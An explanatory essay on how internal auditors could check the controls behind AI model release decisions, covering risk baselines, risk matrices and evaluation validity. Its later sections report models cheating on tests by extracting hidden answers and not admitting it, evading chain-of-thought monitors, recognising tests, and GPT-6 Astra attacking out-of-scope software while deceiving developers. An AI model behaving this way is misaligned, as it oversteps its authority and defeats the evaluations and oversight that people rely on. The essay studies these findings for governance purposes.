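# Internal audit of controls for AI model release decisions

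## What internal auditors do, and how a model release is decided

Internal audit gives an organisation's board of directors independent assurance about its risk management, controls and governance. Internal auditors examine the rules, approvals and safeguards that other staff operate, test whether these work, and tell the board what they found. They do not run the business or choose which risks it takes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline back to the 1930s and describes it as now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

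At a company that develops AI models, the decision to release a model is well worth checking. Releasing a model means making it available on stated terms to users outside the company or to the company's own staff. Before a release, staff judge what harm the model could do (it might help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks), what safeguards exist against that harm, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor examines the controls behind this judgement rather than repeating the judgement itself. A control is any action, rule or mechanism that makes a stated harm less likely or less severe, or reveals it in time to act. Examples include a test the model has to undergo, a filter on its answers, and a signature required before launch. The auditor checks whether the control would work if staff followed it exactly, and whether they did follow it.

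Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a written policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before the company continues to train, use or release it. Outsiders know much less about who checks that the companies follow these policies. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that developers should have internal auditors do this, as companies in other industries do.

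### Two senses of "internal audit"

AI researchers use "audit" for many things. In corporate governance, and in the usage of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, internal audit is a function, usually a team, that evaluates whether a company's risk management, control and governance processes are adequate and effective. It is outside senior management's chain of command and reports directly to the board, typically to the board's audit committee. The head of internal audit is usually called the chief audit executive. Schuett points out that elsewhere people use "internal audit" for any audit that an organisation carries out on itself, whatever is audited and whoever receives the result.

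In October 2024, Anthropic described a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This was an internal audit in the loose sense, and a fairly candid one. Whether it was one in the professional sense depends on who did the work and whom they reported to, and Anthropic describes the reviewers only as "we".

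Whether someone is a company employee is a poor guide to whether they are an internal auditor. Gomez and colleagues consider an in-house team, a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists, and a function outsourced entirely to a contractor. The contractor's staff would be internal auditors in the professional sense if they reported to the board, while employees on a safety team that reviews its own tests would not. Definitions based on contracts can give even odder results. Schuett mentions one under which METR, a research organisation that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would count as an internal auditor because the developers commission its work.

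The internal audit function follows a yearly plan, which the chief audit executive proposes and the board approves. Gomez and colleagues recommend a risk-based plan, which follows the company's largest risks instead of rotating through its departments. They sort the possible audit subjects at an AI developer by level. At the model level, auditors would ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do. At the level of the surrounding systems, they would look at access controls, logging, incident response and the protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would have to steal to run a copy. At the governance level, they would look at safety committees, escalation, release gates and the power to override those gates.

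An auditor who checked only the governance of a release decision would learn whether the right people had signed, but not whether the test results in front of them were sound. Governance is the easiest part to audit because the methods are well established and the structures change slowly. Auditing the model itself requires scarce specialists, and the findings go out of date fastest because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so about three releases would go by between annual audits.

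### The three lines in one release

The IIA's Three Lines Model divides risk work among teams to avoid duplication and gaps. At a developer preparing to offer a new model to paying customers, the first line includes the researchers who train the model, the engineers who build its filters, and the product managers who have promised a release date. They make the product and are ultimately responsible for its risks. Safety and risk staff form the second line. They bring expertise that the first line lacks and challenge its work, for example by asking whether the cyberattack test was hard enough or whether anyone outside the team has tried to get around the filter.

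Auditors are the third line and take no part in the launch. They check whether anyone challenged the launch and whether the challenge could have changed anything. If a risk manager objected to the date, an auditor would look for a record of the objection and check what management did about it. Auditors should not sign the release, because they would later have to audit their own decision. An audit can still delay a launch. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model itself as the most disruptive kind, because staff may have to rerun evaluations before the product can ship.

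AI developers do not fit the scheme neatly. A safety team that designs a filter is doing first-line work on that filter, whatever the team's name. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also run its evaluations, at least during training, and that their incentive to ship quickly may lead them, knowingly or not, to play down a worrying result. Some developers have a separate team run further evaluations before release, using prompts the model's builders have not seen, which is closer to a second line. The scheme also has critics in other industries, though most listed companies use it.

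The third line exists because boards everywhere get most of their information about risk from the executives they oversee. Non-executive directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but they work part-time, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agents (the executives) know more than the principal (the board) they act for. In a model release, the executive who wants to ship may well be the one who summarises the safety tests for the directors.

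Internal audit gives the board a second source of information about risk. A chief risk officer, if the company has one, reports how much risk there is, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust that estimate. For example, the chief audit executive might report that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

Schuett offers OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 as a cautionary case. The directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them and even lied. Many details never became public, and Schuett does not claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome. The case illustrates that a board can lose confidence in what executives tell it, but it is weaker evidence that auditors would have restored that confidence.

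His argument from incentives seems stronger. The safety frameworks he examined all committed developers to pause if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. (Anthropic's original policy did too, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but since a February 2026 rewrite its commitment to delay has depended partly on what competitors do.) A pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and they may come to treat the framework as a set of boxes to tick. Auditors would sit in on meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether that has happened.

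### From final training to monitoring

Developers order the steps of a release differently, and some steps overlap. For example, staff test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and then test the finished version. Further training can remove a model's safety measures, so an auditor would want proof that staff tested the same version the developer releases.

The decision depends most on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Staff compare the results with the thresholds in the safety framework. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Developers also pay outside organizations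 to run tests, including METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. Apollo looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests for skill at cyberattacks.

In 2026 it became clear that evaluations can themselves cause harm. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Controls therefore have to be in place before anyone runs the evaluations that a release depends on.

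Next, staff choose safeguards to match what the tests found. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers:

- limits on who may use the model, and for what;
- classifiers, which are smaller models that read prompts and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones;
- slower and more thorough monitoring after the fact;
- a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

Some trusted customers get exemptions from the classifiers because their legitimate work would otherwise trigger them. Vetting has to replace the classifiers as the safeguard for these customers, so an auditor would want to see who vetted them and on what grounds.

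Staff then write up the case for release. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a particular model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its public models and some internal ones and describes the risk that remains after safeguards. If a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks the company has already analysed in public, Anthropic commits to publishing a separate analysis of it. A model that staff judge to be a modest improvement can be released between Risk Reports without that analysis, so their judgement deserves as much of an auditor's attention as the analysis does.

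After sign-off, a developer can give a small group access to the model first, watch what happens, and then widen or withdraw access. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, so it has to decide whether to publish based on what staff know at the time.

A model's earliest users are often the developer's own researchers, and giving them access is also a release decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment. At the end of November, the company added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This control is unusually easy to audit because the auditor only has to compare two dates.

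Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, partly because users and researchers sometimes discover capabilities long after launch. Anthropic also commits either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in the safety report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them.

### Who signs

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report. They also make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, whose duties include approving relevant decisions about individual models.

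After the two executives approve a Risk Report, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident as Founders Keep*. Explicit approval from the board and the Trust is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

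Directors see the criticism from staff alongside the executives' conclusion. This eases the information problem but does not remove it, because the people who made the decision also pass on the papers.

An auditor would also notice that one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves releases, interprets the policy when its meaning is in doubt, oversees how the company carries it out and receives reports of breaches. To work around this, Anthropic lets staff report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, requires reports about the officer's own conduct to reach a board member, and updates the board on all such reports every quarter. These channels depend on someone deciding to report a problem, whereas an auditor looks for problems without waiting for a report.

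About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to assess whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The company says this review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". A full external review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request one at other times. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive well after the release decision.

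Less is clear about the other two companies. Schuett writes that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as it stood in 2023, the board had to take part in certain decisions and could overrule senior management. He adds that OpenAI had announced a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. When OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, KTVU attributed the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers but did not say who made the decision. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Schuett found that the council was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles, and he does not say who signs off on releases there.

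Those descriptions are old for this field and may not hold for a release in late 2026. An auditor would start from the version in force on the day of sign-off, because it supplies the criteria against which the auditor judges what people did.

### What is public about audit teams at AI developers

Schuett found that frontier developers did not seem to have internal audit functions, board risk committees or chief risk officers. He relied on public information and acknowledged that the companies might have such structures under other names. This has since changed. In job notices, Anthropic describes an internal audit team that works on controls over financial reporting, and OpenAI describes staff who work on financial and security controls.

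Finance is an unsurprising place to begin, at least for Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company uses to register shares for sale to the public, is dated 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. Investors in a listed company rely on its accounts, so a team that tests how the company produces them has plenty to do.

None of these job notices mentions release decisions, but that is only weak evidence that such decisions fall outside the auditors' scope. A job notice describes one post, and audit plans are ordinarily confidential between the chief audit executive and the board, so a team that advertises for accountants could also be planning to review release approvals. Anthropic also commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, but does not say which team will do them. It might be the auditors or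 the safety staff who operate the policy day to day, and the reviews would be internal audit in the professional sense only if the auditors did them.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found plenty of outside assurance on narrow technical points, such as evaluations of particular capabilities and security certificates, but little evidence of assurance on company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. They identified one source of pressure for such assurance as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed. Signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and must ensure the results are reported to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose who does the assessment, and an internal audit team is one option.

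## Inherent risk before any safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose if the controls under review were absent. Staff rate it first and then judge how far the controls reduce it; the remainder is residual risk. Rating inherent risk separately shows how much the controls need to reduce it. If a model could barely help an attacker even without safeguards, a flaw in its filter matters little. The risk-based audit plan that Gomez and colleagues recommend ranks subjects by residual risk, so a mistake in the inherent risk rating can lead auditors to examine the wrong subjects.

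The definition excludes only the controls under review because nobody could sensibly rate a language model's danger in a world with no controls at all, where there were no police, passwords or locks on laboratory freezers. Auditors at an AI developer can test only the developer's own controls, so they treat the outside world's defences as given. Assessing inherent risk still requires deciding which of the developer's protections to disregard, which is difficult because some are inside the model. Staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also put classifiers around it and monitor how people use it.

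### Three baselines

At least three starting points are defensible, and they differ in how they treat refusal training.

| Baseline | What staff imagine away | Is refusal training a control? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant version: a copy trained to comply with every request | Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring | Yes |
| Unfiltered model: the finished model on its own | Classifiers and monitoring | No, it is part of the model |
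| Old safeguards: the new model behind the last release's protections | Only the protections added since the last release | Only the changes since then |

Refusal training makes harm less likely, so it fits the definition of a control. Developers can also adjust it, which makes it look more like a control than a fixed trait of the model. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. But if staff rate inherent risk with the filters off and the refusal training still in place, they have already counted the refusals in that rating. Refusal training may then be left off the list of controls, in which case no auditor will test it.

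The best baseline probably depends on the harm. Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the classifiers, because those run on the developer's computers. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests. A version of the model that does not refuse is therefore the natural baseline for theft, and for publishing weights. It is also the cautious choice for misuse by customers, since a good jailbreak gets around refusals.

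Testing a copy trained to obey every request works less well for harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it. The copy may behave differently from the finished model when left alone with a long task, so the tests could overstate or understate the risk. For that kind of harm, staff need to test the model they will release. METR (2026) had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation, the final checkpoint and one that it calls "railfree". METR's post does not define the word, so an auditor would have to find out which protections OpenAI had removed before using any result from that version.

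Outside evaluators often test something close to the unfiltered model. OpenAI wrote that for one set of cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had disabled the model's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability". With the classifiers on, an attack might fail only because a classifier blocked it. But switching them off also makes the test more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine cyber evaluation, with internet access and some safety filters disabled, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

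The old safeguards baseline suits a company that releases models every few months, because it directly addresses the board's question of whether existing protections will be enough for the new model. It has two weaknesses. If staff compare each model only with the previous one, several small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody rates as a whole. Old safeguards may also be less effective on a new model. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its monitors of their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The evidence came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Even so, staff cannot assume that a monitor will work as well on a new model as it did on the last one.

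### Likelihood times impact

Staff usually turn such judgements into a rating by scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplying the two scores, so a rare nuisance scores 1 and a near-certain catastrophe scores 25. Staff then list the risks and their scores in a risk register, which auditors use when deciding what to examine.

Gomez and colleagues include a short register for an imaginary AI developer, which they offer as an illustration and not as a real assessment. Three risks tie at 15:

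- outsiders misuse the model's hacking ability for a catastrophic cyberattack;
- a state steals the model's weights;
- the model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The register does not give likelihood and impact separately. If both scales run from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, a 15 is either a moderately likely event with the most severe impact or a nearly certain event with moderate impact. A board would presumably want to respond to those differently. The other columns show that the cyber and weapons risks are rising while the theft risk is steady, and that the weapons risk has no date of last assessment. The sample audit plan that follows puts testing for cyber capabilities first, partly because that risk is rising, so the planners needed more than the score.

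A fourth row, rated 10, is the risk that an evaluation fails to detect a dangerous capability. Unlike the risks above it, this is the failure of a check that their ratings depend on. If the evaluation has missed something, the 15 for weapons help may be too low, and a reader could not tell from the scores.

The register also doesn't show whether its ratings are inherent or residual or, if they are inherent, which baseline they use. The choice can easily change the order of the list. Suppose staff give help with weapons the maximum impact of 5. They might rate its likelihood 4 for the compliant version, 3 for the unfiltered model and 2 behind the old safeguards. The same release then scores 20, 15 or 10, even though staff agree on the facts.

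Mixing baselines is worse. The 15 for the unfiltered model already reflects its refusals of dangerous requests, so staff who take off a point of likelihood for those refusals count them twice and arrive at 10. To catch this, an auditor needs to see the baseline and the protections it assumes written next to the score.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

A risk matrix is a table that combines ratings of frequency and severity into a level of priority. Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that organisations use these tables in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. His objection to them is partly mathematical.

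A risk matrix might divide probability (0% to 100%) and loss (0 to 100) into five equal bands each, then score each risk by multiplying its two band numbers. A 39% chance of losing 39 falls in the second band on both scales, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. A 5% chance of losing 95 falls in the lowest band for probability and the highest for loss, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and looks more urgent. But its expected loss (probability multiplied by amount) is only 4.75, compared with 15.2 for the first risk, so anyone who followed the scores would deal with the smaller expected loss first.

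Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the ten-pound spill would rate higher for severity. The matrix therefore rates the weekly spill "high" and the smaller, more frequent one "medium", even though the smaller one adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

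Krisper traces the problem to the use of ordinal scores, which give only an order. Nobody has established that a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is twice as bad as a 2, so multiplying two such scores has no defined meaning. The bands also discard information. A 21% chance of losing 21 has an expected loss of 4.4 and a 39% chance of losing 39 has an expected loss of 15.2, yet both score 4. The top impact band may have no upper limit, so an attack that kills a thousand people and one that kills a hundred million could both score 5. Krisper adds that matrices can do worse than random choice when one factor tends to fall as the other rises. This is a concern for AI developers because the disasters they fear most are presumably also among the least likely.

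Risk managers who defend matrices reply that critics judge them outside the workshops where they are used. In a workshop, a matrix prompts discussion, keeps the meeting on track and makes priorities somewhat more consistent. The discussion may be more useful than the rating, and a matrix with well-defined bands and good information should do better than the bare grids in the critics' examples. Designers can also make each band a fixed multiple of the one below and add the ranks instead of multiplying them. The car industry's hazard analysis works roughly like this, though Krisper complains that the wording of its bands is still ambiguous.

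This is a good argument for using a matrix to set a meeting agenda, but a weaker one for relying only on the product of two scores to decide which of three catastrophic risks to audit this year, or whether a release needs another safeguard.

Krisper would replace matrices with estimates in real units. Staff would give a plausible range for each factor, simulate many outcomes, and plot the chance that losses exceed any given amount. This avoids the reversals, but staff have no record of past AI-assisted pandemics on which to base the ranges. Krisper concedes that no method handles a factor that everyone has overlooked well. AI developers therefore rely heavily on tests of what their models can do.

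### A trial with too few successes

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three ways such tests can fail. A test lacks "construct validity" if it does not measure the property it is supposed to measure, "ecological validity" if it does not resemble real use, and "inference validity" if its results do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Good evidence for one kind of validity does not make up for a failure in another.

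*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use than most earlier studies, which had asked models written questions about biology or asked people to plan experiments on paper. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers switched on, so the trial came close to the unfiltered baseline.

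The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). An executive who wants to release a model might summarise this as "no measurable uplift", where uplift means the extra ability a model gives its user.

That summary would be accurate but misleading. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer did, and nine successes are too few to draw much from. If AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial like this one would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time.

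The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. Other results also hinted at a benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

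The trial is much better evidence about ordinary beginners in mid-2025 than about the worst case in late 2026. A real project would have been harder, because participants did each task separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But the trial may also understate the risk, because 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, a determined attacker might use the tools more skilfully, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, which is the part of inherent risk that safety frameworks mostly address.

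### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests' contents. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

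How long the time horizon is depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | METR gives none |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. One problem is that its tasks are too short for current models. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model can do nearly every task in a test, the results set a minimum for its ability but provide little information about the maximum.

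When a model steals the answers to a test, the test loses construct validity, and it is hard to tell whether the resulting score is too high or too low. Counting a stolen answer as a success overstates the model's skill at software engineering, but counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. For someone rating the risk of cyberattacks, breaking into the part of a test that holds the answers is itself evidence of the dangerous ability.

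METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but the conclusion no longer rests mainly on the measurement that METR set out to make. An auditor would want the release papers to make this clear, instead of quoting "11.3 hours" as if it were a precise measurement.

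Cheating is common enough that an auditor should ask about it for any evaluation. AISI reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour tried to cheat, that models did not reliably admit it when asked, and that they often left no trace of it in their reasoning. The Decoder reports that cheating rates for five models on AISI's cyber tasks ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

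### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that leading models can often tell, and introduces a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found this ability among openly available models, in experiments on 37 of them from seven families. It separates the question of whether models recognise a test from whether that recognition changes how safely they behave.

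*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, measured how often models seemed to suspect a test during hazardous tasks. Where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, this happened in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones in which the model controlled the robot. Most of the episodes with apparent suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

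If suspecting a test made the model act more safely, tests would understate the danger. A model that acted unsafely in 39% of episodes when it suspected nothing would show an unsafe rate of about 32% in a test that aroused suspicion half the time. But the comparison does not prove that suspicion was the cause, because a flagrantly dangerous request might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In that case, it would behave much the same with real users. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid anyway.

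Better test results are ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. If a later model showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of bad behaviour would normally support a lower rating in a risk register, but here staff would need other evidence before lowering it.

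### Simulated attacks with safeguards off

Some recent cyber tests avoid the problem of too few successes. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with serious defences and no planted way in, and told models to take control of its research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

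Twelve out of twelve shows strong capability, but it does not measure the likelihood of a successful attack on a real company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. The test therefore left out some of the defenders' controls as well as the developer's. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, the models might have done even better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

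Other AISI tests looked at what a model does without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which AISI gave models a security test and checked whether they attacked software outside its scope. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, so the damage spreads to everyone who uses it. With its cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. During this activity, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

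Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

These figures are closer to an inherent risk rating than anything in the biology trial, since they are rates for a specific harmful act with a specific control removed. But 29.2% is the rate of attacks in runs that AISI designed to look for them, so it can't go straight into the likelihood column. The likelihood that matters to a board also depends on how often customers will put the model in a similar position. If one session in ten thousand resembled the test and the model behaved the same way, the rate would be about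 three attacks per hundred thousand sessions. Nobody outside the developer is likely to know how many sessions resemble the test, and the developer may not know before release either.

A completed attack on a simulated target does not establish that a real project's maintainers would have accepted the malicious code, or how much damage would have followed. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently. That could have made it more careful, or more reckless if it concluded that nobody could get hurt. AISI says only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" in the real world. An auditor should also ask how many runs there were, because 7 attacks in 24 runs and 70 in 240 both come to 29.2%, but the rate from the smaller sample is much less certain.

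The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may be more informative than either figure alone, because AISI tested both models in the same kind of simulation. It suggests that the newer model is more dangerous in this respect. But OpenAI seems to have reached the opposite conclusion in its own tests, finding Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

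Both findings could be true, because a model might stay within its limits more often in everyday coding but go further beyond them when a difficult security task gives it a reason to. AISI drew on earlier incidents when assessing the model's behaviour, while OpenAI's large simulation drew on its own staff's work. Staff would rate Astra below its predecessor for how often it oversteps, based on OpenAI's evidence, but above it for the chance of a serious attack, based on AISI's, so the register needs a separate entry for each.

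## Controls and the risk and control matrix

After staff rate a model's inherent risk, they list the controls that should reduce it. Auditors expand the list into a risk and control matrix, a table that shows each risk with its controls, their owners, the evidence each control leaves and the tests the auditors will run. Several things look like controls but aren't, and if one is entered in the control column, the rest of its row is useless.

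### Policies, intentions and measurements

A control reduces a harm or reveals it in time to act, so somebody or something has to take action. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes control activities as actions an organisation establishes through its policies and procedures. COSO, an American group of five accounting, finance and auditing bodies including the IIA, publishes a widely used framework for internal control.

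A policy has no effect until someone carries it out. "No model reaches customers until its safeguards meet our requirements" is a policy. The matching control might be a deployment system that blocks any launch without a named executive's approval, together with that executive's check of each requirement. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies. An auditor who read only those documents might have been satisfied, but Equifax had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

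Intentions are vaguer than controls. "We will watch closely for cyber misuse after launch" doesn't specify who will watch, what they will look for or what they will do if they find it. An auditor can check a more specific statement, such as "An analyst reviews every high-severity alert within a day and suspends any account that is preparing an attack."

Telling a model what not to do is a borderline case of a control. AISI's narrower instructions to GPT-6 Astra may have made its attacks rarer, which would make the instructions a control, but they worked only as far as the model complied. Cutting the model's connection to everything outside the authorised systems does not depend on its compliance.

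A measurement is the easiest of these to mistake for a control because it produces numbers that someone usually looks at. COSO describes a company that uses a model to check expense claims and tracks its precision (the share of flagged claims that really are problems) and its recall (the share of real problems that it flags). A chart of those figures is a measurement. It is part of a control at this company because a fall below a set level in any month triggers retraining, and staff cannot use the retrained model until they have tested it beside the old one and several people have signed off.

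### When an evaluation counts as a control

Dangerous-capability evaluations are measurements too. Suppose two companies test the same model and get the same alarming score for hacking ability. At one company, staff file the report and launch on the planned date. At the other, a score above a set level delays the launch until a safeguard has passed its own test. Only the second company's evaluation makes the public safer, because the first company would have released the same product without running the test.

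An evaluation can reveal a danger in time to act, which is part of the definition of a control. Executives who see an alarming score may well hesitate even if no rule requires them to, and that is a good reason to run evaluations. But an auditor cannot test whether an executive would hesitate, and a board should not count on it when the same executive has promised customers a launch date.

It seems best to treat an evaluation as only part of a control. The control also requires a threshold that staff set before they see the results, a named person who has to respond, and enough authority and time for that person to change the outcome. Gomez and colleagues include both the evaluation and the deployment decision, which depend on each other, in their list of points at which a company could stop cyber misuse.

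Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether the two halves connect by looking for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body that publishes security standards, includes a similar step in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). Auditors confirm that security metrics guide decisions to deploy a model or roll it back. If an auditor finds no such case, either no model has come near a threshold or the thresholds don't affect decisions. Examining the recorded case in which a model came closest to a threshold would probably help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

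### Kinds of control

Controls differ in when they act. A preventive control acts before the harm, such as a classifier that blocks an answer. A detective control reveals a harm or an attempt at one, such as an alert that a user keeps asking how to break into a power company's network. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage, such as suspending the account or withdrawing the model. COSO recommends all three kinds for each significant risk. The same software can be a different kind of control depending on its settings. For example, a classifier that only flags conversations for someone to read later is detective rather than preventive.

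The credit a detective control deserves depends on whether anyone can still undo the harm. In one of COSO's cases, an accounting team used AI to record expenses, and the model missed a monthly cost after a supplier switched to quarterly bills. The team found the omission in its month-end checks and corrected it with an adjustment the following month. If staff at an AI developer discover on Thursday that a user obtained a working attack program on Monday, they can close the account, but the user still has the program. Detection is more valuable against someone who needs the model's help for weeks, because closing the account can stop them before they finish.

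Controls can also be manual, such as a person reviewing an evaluation report, or automated, such as a program comparing two files. An automated control normally does the same thing every time until someone changes it, which makes it easier to check. This does not hold for a classifier, which is automated but gives statistical results. It will let some dangerous requests through, and attackers will look for them.

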